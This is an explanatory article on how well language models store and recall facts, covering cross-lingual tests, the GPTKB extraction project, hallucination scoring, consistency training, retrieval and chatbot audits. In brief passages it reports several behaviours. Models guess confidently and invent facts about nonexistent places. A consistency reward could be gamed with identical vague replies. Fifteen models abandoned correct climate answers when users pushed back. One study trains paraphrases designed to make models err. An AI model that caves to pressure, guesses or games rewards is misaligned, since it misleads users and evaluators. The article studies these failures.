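*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) tested 30 open models on the same 3,300 quiz questions in six European languages. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. The models averaged 51 percent in English and French and between 45 and 47 percent in Italian, German, Spanish and Dutch. Some models' scores varied more between languages. A Granite model with 8 billion weights scored 46 percent in English and 38 to 40 percent in the other languages, although its developers had trained it on all six. LLaMmlein, which was trained on German, scored higher in German (46 percent) than in English (43 percent).

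A gap of 6 points between two languages means a model's results differ on at least 6 percent of the questions. The true figure is probably higher, since gains and losses can cancel out, as they did with paraphrases. The multiple-choice format does not explain the differences, since *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) describes four models' free-form answers as "systematically unstable" across languages.

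The quiz also shows that questions that are easy for models may not be easy for people. All 30 models correctly gave the diameter of a golden sphere in Auroville, India, but only four correctly answered what is on the pin that Katniss receives in *The Hunger Games*. In a small comparison, human players' scores fell gradually as the questions on a topic became harder. On topics where the models did badly, they scored about as low on beginner questions as on expert ones.

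A model might do worse in Dutch because it never learned the fact from Dutch text, but if it learned the fact in another language, the problem is partly recall. To test this, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues changed the language in which a model looks for an answer (*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, 2026). They told the model, in the language of the question, to consider which culture the fact belongs to, choose a language on that basis, answer in that language and translate the answer back. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast. The table shows the improvement over answering directly, in percentage points.

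| Language in which the model works | Facts with Wikipedia coverage in every language tested | Facts with a Wikipedia article in only one |
|---|---|---|
| The language of the question | 7 | 6 |
| English | 12 | 9 |
| A language the model chooses | 16 | 15 |

The top row shows the benefit of thinking alone. Choosing a language more than doubled that benefit with the same amount of compute, no web search and no change to the weights, so the models must already have been able to produce many of these facts. The improvement was just as large for facts that Wikipedia covers in the language of the question, so a lack of text in that language can't be the whole explanation. The models' answers also became more consistent across languages, by more than the rise in accuracy would explain.

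Names may be part of the difficulty. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that models hardly ever recall a fact consistently in two languages if they fail to connect the two versions of the names involved. A model trained on English text about Bobby Paterson may have stored the fact, but it has to recognise his name in Bulgarian or Japanese script before it can use what it stored.

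## Extracting a model's stored facts on a large scale

Test questions can only cover subjects that their writers thought of. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, call this availability bias, psychologists' term for judging by whichever examples come to mind. They found that GPT-4o-mini contains a lot of knowledge about art periods and hobbies, which existing databases do not cover. Questions drawn from those databases would miss this knowledge, and a high score on them would be little evidence of the model's accuracy on other subjects.

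Asking a model what it knows does not help much either. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it knew more about Chinese or Canadian entities. It answered that it probably knew more about Chinese ones, because China is better documented. But in the facts that researchers had extracted from GPT-4.1, Canadian entities outnumbered Chinese ones by more than three to one.

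### Starting from one engineer

Hu and colleagues' method, GPTKB, uses a model's answers to choose the next questions. It starts from a single name, that of Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who anticipated hyperlinks.

1. The researchers give the model the name and ask for every fact it knows, each as a subject, a relation and an object (for example, Vannevar Bush, birth place, Everett). The prompt suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. If the model doesn't know the subject, it should return an empty list.
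2. The model separates the objects that are named entities, such as MIT, from those that are not, such as dates.
3. The researchers repeat the first step with each new entity. MIT is one step from Bush, Alan Turing is two and Kyoto is three.
4. After ten rounds, a program merges relations that seem to mean the same thing, such as "isA" and "instanceOf".

The program compares each relation with all the more common ones and finds the most similar name. It merges the two if their similarity is above this threshold:

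$$1.4\times\frac{\log f}{\log f_{\max}}$$

Here $f$ is the number of times the relation appears and $f_{\max}$ is that number for the most common relation. The threshold stays between 0.75 and 0.95. In the first version of GPTKB, which came from GPT-4o-mini, the most common relation appeared about 3 million times. A relation that appeared 10,000 times would need a similarity of 0.86 to merge, while one that appeared fewer than about 3,000 times would need only 0.75. Rare relations merge more easily, which removes clutter but risks combining relations that differ in meaning.

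In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models at the time. This took 18 days and cost $14,136. It produced 100 million facts about 6.1 million entities, and merging reduced the number of relations from 936,000 to 381,000.

A collection this large can reveal patterns that nobody would have thought to test for. For example, Ghosh and colleagues found that its 18th-century dates cluster in 1753 and 1758. Carl Linnaeus published the books that founded the modern naming of plants and animals in those years, and most of the facts with those dates give the year someone described a species.

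### Three facts in four

To estimate accuracy, Hu and colleagues checked 1,000 random facts from version 1.5. For each, software searched the web, and another language model, Llama 3.1, judged whether the top five results supported the fact. The model rated 75.5 percent of the facts true, 5.0 percent plausible and 19.5 percent false. In a manual check of 100 facts, 75 percent were correct and 14 percent incorrect. Most of the others made too little sense to judge.

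Ghosh and colleagues contrast this with the 90.2 percent that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.1 on MMLU, a standard exam in academic subjects. They conclude that the model's factual accuracy is lower than common tests suggest. But MMLU is multiple choice, so a model can guess, and many of its questions require reasoning. In GPTKB, the model has to produce each answer itself, often about an obscure entity, but it can also choose which facts to state. Because the tasks differ in these ways, the 15-point difference does not measure how far MMLU overstates the model's factual accuracy.

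Ghosh and colleagues also checked facts by hand until they had 50 that they could not verify as correct.

- In 32 of them, the object was wrong but usually related to the right one. For example, GPTKB gives William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. He represented the 17th, and he died in 1901.
- In nine, the subject did not exist, was ambiguous or was very obscure.
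- In nine, the relation made little sense, probably because of faulty merging. One fact gives the "method" of the television series *Connections* as tt0078588, which is its identifier in a film database.

So roughly a fifth of these errors may come from the extraction method rather than the model. If the same proportion holds for the whole collection, and all the affected facts were true before merging, the share of true facts would rise from 75.5 to about 80 percent.

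The share of false facts is less certain because it depends heavily on the judge. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) compared three judges on facts from a later version, GPTKB 2.0. One judge, Llama 4 Scout, used fixed web searches, much like the judge of version 1.5, while the other two wrote their own searches.

| Judge | True (%) | Plausible (%) | False (%) |
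|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.9 | 0 | 19.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.2 | 19.2 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.9 | 11.7 | 1.4 |

The judges roughly agreed on how many facts were true, but Llama 4 Scout rated more than ten times as many false as either of the others. The 19.5 percent for version 1.5 may therefore include many facts for which a fixed search found no support. However, the manual check of that version found 14 percent to be incorrect, so the choice of judge can't account for all of the 19.5 percent.

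Version 2.0 of GPTKB draws its facts from GPT-5.1 and gives each entity a short description, so that the city of Munich and the film *Munich* have separate entries. In a manual check of 200 facts, 94.5 percent were true. An automatic judge rated 92.8 percent true, but *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that this fell to 80.0 percent when the judge could not see the descriptions. The lower figure is the fairer one to compare with version 1.5, which had no descriptions, so much of the apparent improvement may come from making clear what each fact is about.

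### Half the people from four countries

GPTKB 1.5 records far more people from English-speaking countries than their populations would suggest. The table shows some of Ghosh and colleagues' figures.

| Nationality | Share in GPTKB (%) | Share of world population (%) |
|---|---|---|
| American | 31.5 | 4.3 |
| British | 12.4 | 0.8 |
| Canadian | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Australian | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Indian | 3.6 | 18.2 |
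| Chinese | about 1 | 17.6 |

The four most common nationalities in GPTKB account for half of the nationalities recorded there but only 6 percent of the world's people. The comparison is rough because GPTKB also includes historical figures and fictional characters, but its cities show a similar imbalance. Of the 63,000 cities, 32 percent are in the United States and 2.7 percent are in China.

Some of this imbalance reflects whom people write about, so Wikidata, a large volunteer-maintained database, is a useful second comparison. Hu and colleagues found that the first version of GPTKB favoured English-speaking nationalities even more than Wikidata does. They attribute this to the training text, which is probably mostly English. The English prompts may also have contributed.

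The two collections also differ in subject matter. Scholarly articles make up 38 percent of Wikidata's entries and people 10 percent, whereas people make up 19 percent of GPTKB 1.5. Only 43 percent of the subjects in GPTKB 1.5 appear in Wikidata. Some of the others are invented or duplicates, but absence from Wikidata is weak evidence that an entity doesn't exist. In a sample of entities from version 2.0, 37 percent were missing from Wikidata, and about nine in ten of those could be confirmed as real from web sources.

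### One-way marriages

If Anna is Ben's spouse, Ben is Anna's, so a complete and consistent collection would contain both facts. Ghosh and colleagues found both directions for only 23 percent of sibling links and 16 percent of spouse links in version 1.5.

However, a link may be missing only because the model listed other facts about Ben or because the process ended before reaching him. To test whether incomplete extraction explained the gaps, Ghosh and colleagues took 100 spouse links that lacked a counterpart and asked GPT-4.1 for the missing one. It gave the expected name 9 percent of the time, returned nothing 13 percent of the time and gave a wrong answer in the other cases. If those 100 links are typical, asking about every missing link would raise the share of two-way spouse links from 16 to about 24 percent, so incomplete extraction explains only a small part of the gaps.

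Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the model can't judge whether a relation is symmetric, but their experiment did not test that. A model might correctly answer that marriage is symmetric and still fail to recall a particular husband, as in the reversal failure. Many of these links may also join a famous person to an obscure one, whose name alone may not identify them. If GPTKB lists a politician's wife as Mary Smith, a question about Mary Smith's husband has many right answers. Some of the original marriage claims may also be false.

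Names cause other inconsistencies. The first version of GPTKB has separate entries for one German river under the names "The Elbe River", "River Elbe", "Elbe River", "river Elbe" and "Elbe". Three entries give its length as 1,094 kilometres and two as 1,091, which is a real failure of self-consistency. Ghosh and colleagues found 112,000 entities in version 1.5 that GPTKB links to entries under other names, and they estimate that such duplicates inflate the entity count by at least 2 percent.

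The opposite problem occurs when one name refers to two entities. More than 4,000 family links connect a fictional character to a real person. For example, the entry for Alexander Hamilton describes the character in the musical *Hamilton* and says he is married to Eliza Hamilton, but her entry describes the historical person. The method partly causes this, because the prompt for her entry contained only her name, so the model could not tell which Eliza Hamilton to describe.

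### What a model leaves out

A single extraction captures only some of what a model can state. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times, 52 of the answers contained about 21 facts each. Together, these 52 answers contained 79 different facts, though some differed only in wording. Each fact appeared in an average of 14 answers.

Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, repeated the whole process ten times with GPT-4.1-mini, limiting it to ancient Babylon. Each run found about 1,700 entities, but two runs shared on average only a third of their combined entities. When near-identical names counted as matches, about 58 percent of the entities in one run had a match in another. Starting from a different entity made almost no difference, so the choice of Vannevar Bush as the starting point probably matters little. The language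 of the prompt mattered much more. Turkish prompts produced 412 entities. Italian prompts had produced 11,759, many of them slight variations on the same name, when the researchers stopped the run after four days.

These omissions can distort comparisons within the collection. Version 1.5 labels people female 1.16 times as often as male, but it gives a gender for only 22 percent of people. In the first version, "female" also appeared more often than "male", even though male first names outnumbered female ones. The models are apparently more likely to give a gender for women than for men, so counting these labels is a poor way to estimate how many women a model has stored facts about.

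Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, measured how much models leave out. They gave the GPTKB prompt to 20 models for 500 subjects with Wikipedia articles and compared the answers with facts from Wikipedia and other web pages. No model covered more than 35 percent of those facts. GPT-5 Nano was the most accurate, with sources supporting 82.7 percent of its statements, but it covered only 8.9 percent of the facts.

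A model with low coverage may still have stored the missing facts, because the prompt requests only a few facts about less popular subjects. When Giordano and Razniewski changed the suggested number of facts, GPT-5.4's coverage ranged from 20.7 to 27.4 percent, and the higher coverage came with lower accuracy. In another test, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes the model less likely to discuss individuals.

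The models also stated facts when they should have given none. Giordano and Razniewski asked about 100 entities that don't exist, such as the Valdora Strait. GPT-5.4 stated facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91.

The detailed findings about marriages, nationalities and errors in version 1.5 concern only GPT-4.1, and other models may state very different facts. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write encyclopaedia articles, starting from Vannevar Bush and following the links in each article. Among the first 120,000 articles from each model, only 7.3 percent of the subjects appeared in all three sets. Saeed and Razniewski attribute this to differences in knowledge, but the figure probably exaggerates those differences, because the links in a model's early articles determine which subjects it reaches next, and even repeated runs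 of one model overlap only partly.

### Why obscure entities did not lower accuracy

The accuracy of GPT-4.1's facts did not fall noticeably in later rounds, even though fewer of the entities in those rounds appeared in Wikidata. This seems to conflict with question-answering tests, in which models had more trouble recalling rare facts than popular ones.

The main reason is probably that a question test sets the questions, while GPTKB lets the model choose which facts to state. A model might know 80 facts about Einstein and five about the mayor of a small town. If it lists only those facts, it will be equally accurate about both people, but it will fail most set questions about the mayor. GPTKB's prompt encourages the model to list only what it knows by suggesting fewer facts for less popular subjects.

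The evidence for constant accuracy is also fairly weak. Ghosh and colleagues checked only about 100 facts per round, so each round's accuracy has a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points, and they could have missed a modest decline. The number of steps from Vannevar Bush is an imperfect measure of obscurity, since one of his lesser-known colleagues may appear before a famous footballer.

The quality of smaller models' facts did fall with distance from Bush, though GPT-4o-mini's did not collapse. Saeed and Razniewski checked GPT-5-mini's articles against Wikipedia when it covered the same subjects. Wikipedia supported 85 percent of the claims in articles two steps from Bush, but only 56 percent in those six steps away. The share that it neither supported nor contradicted rose from 14 to 43 percent, while the share that it contradicted was at most 1.4 percent at any of these distances.

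Saeed and Razniewski infer that the model remains accurate about obscure subjects and that there is too little evidence to check its claims. But a claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention could be true or invented, and an invented detail is easier to disprove when an article is long. Since models recall rare facts less reliably in other tests, some of the 43 percent are probably false.

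## What further training, thinking and web search change

Further training to answer questions did not stop the models from inventing facts about the Valdora Strait, which does not exist. However, Kalai and colleagues cite several techniques for training models on human or AI feedback that reduce hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and popular misconceptions. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 correctly answered 83 percent of the TruthfulQA questions about popular myths, whereas the best model of 2021 was truthful on 58 percent. The two studies graded answers differently, and GPT-5 had different pre-training, so later training may explain only part of the improvement.

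Further training can also do harm or make no difference. Kalai and colleagues cite 2024 work in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. Instruction tuning did not generally improve plausibility judgements measured with log probabilities.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after later training largely because of how researchers score tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model, like a student taking such an exam, can therefore gain points by guessing but not by leaving a question blank.

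Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions and both know the answers to 60. On the other 40, one model declines to answer, while the other guesses and is right a quarter of the time.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score without a penalty | Score with one point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guessing model | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |

The two models have equal knowledge, but the guessing model leads by 10 points under ordinary scoring. With a one-point penalty per error, the cautious model leads by 20 points.

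The same reasoning applies to a single question. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and an error costs *k* points, the expected score for answering is

$$p-k(1-p)$$

If a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and declining scores zero, a model should answer only if its probability *p* of being right is greater than $k/(k+1)$. That threshold is 50 percent with a penalty of one point and 75 percent with a penalty of three. Without a penalty, the model should always answer. A randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is about 0.003, compared with zero for declining. Ordinary scoring also favours a specific date over a vaguer but true answer such as "sometime in autumn".

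Kalai and colleagues conclude that researchers should change how they score the main tests. They think a few specialised hallucination tests would not be enough, because most of the main tests would still reward guessing.

The arithmetic is sound, but how much of models' behaviour it explains is less certain, because that depends on the rewards developers use in training, which are mostly secret. A penalty also helps only if a model can tell which of its answers are likely to be right. GPT-4 became worse at this after reinforcement learning, at least on multiple-choice questions. Nor does a penalty add knowledge, so the cautious model in the example still can't answer 40 of the questions.

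### Scores on a test that penalises errors

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that takes one point off for each error. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. One asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton. The right answer is 24.8, and an answer of 25 counts as partly right. The models have no web search or documents, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The net score is

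$$100\times\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

where *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* the number that are partly correct, *i* the number that are incorrect and *a* the number of questions the model declined to answer. It ranges from −100 to 100.

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question.

Scores have risen a lot since then. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with 44. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released a new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, without the questions that had become too easy. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the v1.1 leaderboard with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

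The table shows results for five models. Some figures were calculated from the published rates and may be off by a point. In the remaining cases, the model gave a partly right answer or declined to answer.

| Model | Version of the test | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | First | 36 | 31 | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | First | 39 | 49 | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | First | 16 | 22 | −6 |
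| Claude Fable 5.1 | First | 67 | 24 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 54 |

GPT-5 knew more than twice as many answers as Claude 4.5 Haiku but had a lower net score, because it guessed so often.

Most of the improvement between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1 came from knowing more. The share of right answers rose by 31 percentage points, while the share of wrong ones fell by only about 7. When Claude 4.1 Opus did not give a right answer, it gave a wrong one about half the time, compared with 73 percent of the time for Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis calls this figure the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that Fable 5.1 had more right answers than its immediate predecessor, Fable 5 (67.2 percent compared with 65.4), but guessed more, and the two effects cancelled out.

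Gemini 4 Carbon, by contrast, leads because it makes few errors. It had fewer right answers than Fable 5.1, but its hallucination rate was only 11 percent. Fable 5.1 would come out ahead if the penalty for an error were less than about half a point. It might therefore suit someone who can easily check its answers, while someone who can't would probably be better off with Gemini.

The hallucination rate is misleading on its own, since a model can lower it by declining to answer. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the first version of the test, at 1 percent. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4 percent. Argon was not among the three models with the highest net scores, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

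These scores do not estimate how often a model is wrong in ordinary use, because Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer and used the results of many leading models to make sure the set was hard enough. The Fable scores also include some answers from other models, because Anthropic's system sends a question to another model when its safety filters flag it. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8 percent of tasks across all its tests.

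In the same June results, Artificial Analysis noted that larger models generally gave more correct answers, at least among models whose weights are public. This fits the earlier evidence that larger models store more facts.

Extra thinking seems to add little once a model thinks at length. Fable 5.1 got 68 percent of answers right at its highest thinking setting and 67 percent at the next one down. On the first version of the test, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at its "high" setting and 43 at "xhigh". Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovers many facts that a model has encoded but can't recall directly. Their finding is compatible with these results because they compared thinking with no thinking at all.

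### Training a model to agree with itself

In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), researchers from the bank Capital One and the University of Maryland trained models to give the same answer when a question is reworded, which a penalty for errors does not directly reward. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each answer a reward and adjusts the model's weights to make answers with higher rewards more probable.

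For each question, another language model writes *n* wordings, and the model in training answers each of them *g* times. The reward for an answer is its average similarity to the answers for all the other wordings:

$$r_{ij}=\frac{1}{(n-1)g}\sum_{u\neq i}\sum_{m=1}^{g}\text{sim}(o_{ij},o_{um})$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the model's *j*-th answer to wording *i*. The similarity measure, BLEU, counts the words and short phrases that two answers share. With five wordings and six answers to each, one question requires 720 comparisons, so the researchers used a random sample of them.

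Suppose a model answers three wordings of the question about Australia's capital twice each. It answers "Canberra" once and "Sydney" once for the first wording, and "Canberra" three times and "Sydney" once for the other two. If identical answers have a similarity of 1 and different ones 0, "Canberra" gets a reward of 0.75 for the first wording because it matches three of the four answers to the other wordings, while "Sydney" matches one and gets 0.25. Training compares answers to the same wording with each other, so it makes "Canberra" more probable for that wording.

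But if the model had answered "Sydney" three times out of four for the other wordings, "Sydney" would get the higher reward, and training would make this wrong answer more probable. If it always answered "Sydney", every answer would get the maximum reward and training would change nothing. The reward depends only on agreement, so it strengthens whichever answer is already most common, right or wrong.

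Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's majority result on SimpleQA was correct no more often than its answer to the original wording. Moving every answer to the majority would therefore probably have made the model more stable but no more accurate.

When the right answers are available, the Capital One and Maryland researchers add a second reward, for accuracy. They tested their method on six sets of questions with a Llama model of 8 billion weights and a Qwen model of 3 billion. They report that it made answers significantly more consistent across different wordings of a question and preserved or improved accuracy. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from ordinary practice on questions with known answers, which the accuracy reward requires.

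For questions that need a long answer, the researchers used no right answers, so a model could increase its reward by giving the same vague reply to every wording of a question. They acknowledge that such replies would be consistent but unhelpful, and that a model can also be inconsistent while being accurate if it gives different valid answers.

Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to write paraphrases that cause a second model to make mistakes. The paraphrasing model gets no reward if DeepSeek-V3, used as a judge, classifies a paraphrase as changing the meaning. Otherwise, it gets a higher reward for paraphrases that differ more from one another and for those that change the second model's answer from right to wrong.

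They then counted only questions that a model had answered correctly in the original wording. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 got 10 percent of these wrong when given one paraphrase. Given five paraphrases of each question, it got at least one wrong for 26 percent of the questions. That figure would be about 41 percent if errors were independent and equally likely on every question, so they seem to concentrate on certain questions. A small Qwen model did much worse, with 40 and 87 percent.

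These error rates should be higher than ordinary rewording would produce, because Yu and colleagues designed the paraphrases to cause errors. The count also includes questions that a model first got right by luck and leaves out questions that a paraphrase would have helped the model answer. The results are therefore good evidence that right answers can be unstable, but not that rewording lowers accuracy overall.

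In a small follow-up, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the paraphrases and found that it answered more accurately across wordings. Each paraphrase has the same known answer as the original question, so this kind of training can reward correct answers as well as consistent ones. However, it can only cover questions whose answers someone already knows.

### What web search adds

A model that can search doesn't need to have stored a fact to use it. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program called a retriever selects documents that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. This can supply rare facts and facts from after the model's knowledge cutoff. It can also prevent reversal failures, because models can easily use a fact in either direction when it is in the prompt.

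The documents don't replace a model's parametric knowledge, however. The weights stay the same and still determine how the model interprets the documents. What the model has learned can conflict with what it retrieves, and always trusting one over the other would lead to errors. If a model has learned that the Tokyo Olympics took place in 2021 and retrieves a 2019 article that gives 2020 as the date, it should trust its weights. It should trust the retrieved article if it had learned only the earlier plan and the article reports the postponement.

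Slocum and colleagues found that models often used a false fact from the prompt but abandoned it when challenged. That is reassuring when the fact is false, but a model might also abandon a surprising fact that is true.

A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Jackson and colleagues point out that it has to understand the context and any acronyms in a question before it can write a useful search query. It must also recognise when it doesn't know something, or it may answer from memory when it should have searched.

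Rewording a question can change which passages a retriever finds. One common kind of retriever converts the question and every passage in a collection into lists of numbers, then selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. One bank customer might ask how to close a savings account, and another might ask for the steps to shut one down. These questions mean the same thing, but their numbers differ slightly, so the retriever may select different passages.

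The Capital One and Maryland researchers measured this effect with a retriever that selected five Wikipedia passages for each wording. They calculated overlap by dividing the number of passages selected for both wordings by the number of different passages in the two sets combined. If two sets of five share three passages, they contain seven different passages, so the overlap is 3/7, or about 43 percent.

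They also had a language model judge whether the answers to different wordings conveyed the same information. They tested answers based on the passages the retriever found for each wording, and answers based on the same passages for every wording. The table shows results for the Llama model before consistency training, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Questions | Overlap of passages | Agreement of answers, separate passages | Agreement of answers, same passages |
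|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 32.5 | 77.8 | 88.5 |
| HotpotQA (short factual answers) | 46.0 | 62.5 | 71.9 |
| MuSiQue (several facts needed) | 36.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| ELI5 (long explanations) | 27.1 | 62.8 | 74.2 |

Using the same passages for every wording of a question always made the answers more consistent, but it removed only between a quarter and a half of the shortfall from a perfect consistency score of 100. The rest came from the model, which gave different answers to different wordings even with identical evidence.

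The trivia questions had the most consistent answers despite having less overlap than most, probably because many passages state the same well-known facts. The model and retriever in this experiment are much simpler than those in current chatbots, so these figures are not reliable estimates for commercial products.

### Audits of chatbots in use

Chatbots combine pre-training, later training, thinking and often web search. Several organisations have tested the combined result by asking chatbots questions and checking the answers.

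Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. Its staff then scored the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The five criteria were factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is worded differently. This is close to self-consistency, though a chatbot that searches the web should change its answer when the facts change.

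The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented old information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure. Several also gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, and in one of these a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

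With only 22 questions, the audit can identify kinds of error but can't give a reliable error rate. Repeating it daily was still valuable, because someone who tested a chatbot only on the Monday in the title would have recorded a right answer and missed the wrong answer it gave the day before.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of questions. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation even after Full Fact had published articles correcting it, so a correction on the web does not ensure that a chatbot will find or use it.

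News is another difficult subject. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. They found that the assistants routinely misrepresented news content, whatever the language, country or product. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35 percent of their answers on controversial news topics, up from 18 percent a year earlier. NewsGuard asks only about subjects on which false claims are circulating, so this is not an error rate for news in general. Both studies are more than a year old and tested models that developers have since replaced.

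Information about public services is less contentious, and model size may matter less for it. The Open Data Institute wrote more than 22,000 questions with answers from material on the British government's website, and tested 11 models on them. It concluded that the high variance in the models' answers undermines trust. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, smaller models often did about as well as large commercial ones. But on AA-Omniscience, larger models generally answered more questions correctly, possibly because it tests specialist facts, which appear in fewer documents.

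IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which 15 models gave accurate answers about climate change and then abandoned them after users pushed back. The models had already produced the right answers but failed to stay consistent with them, and more knowledge would not necessarily have prevented this.

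Audits like these measure what users experience, but they can't separate errors in a model's weights from errors in its search or its sources. A chatbot that gives last year's rate for a state benefit may have answered from memory, found an old page, relied on a government page that was itself out of date, or misread the right page. To tell these apart, an auditor would need to ask the same question with search turned off and inspect the documents the chatbot retrieved.
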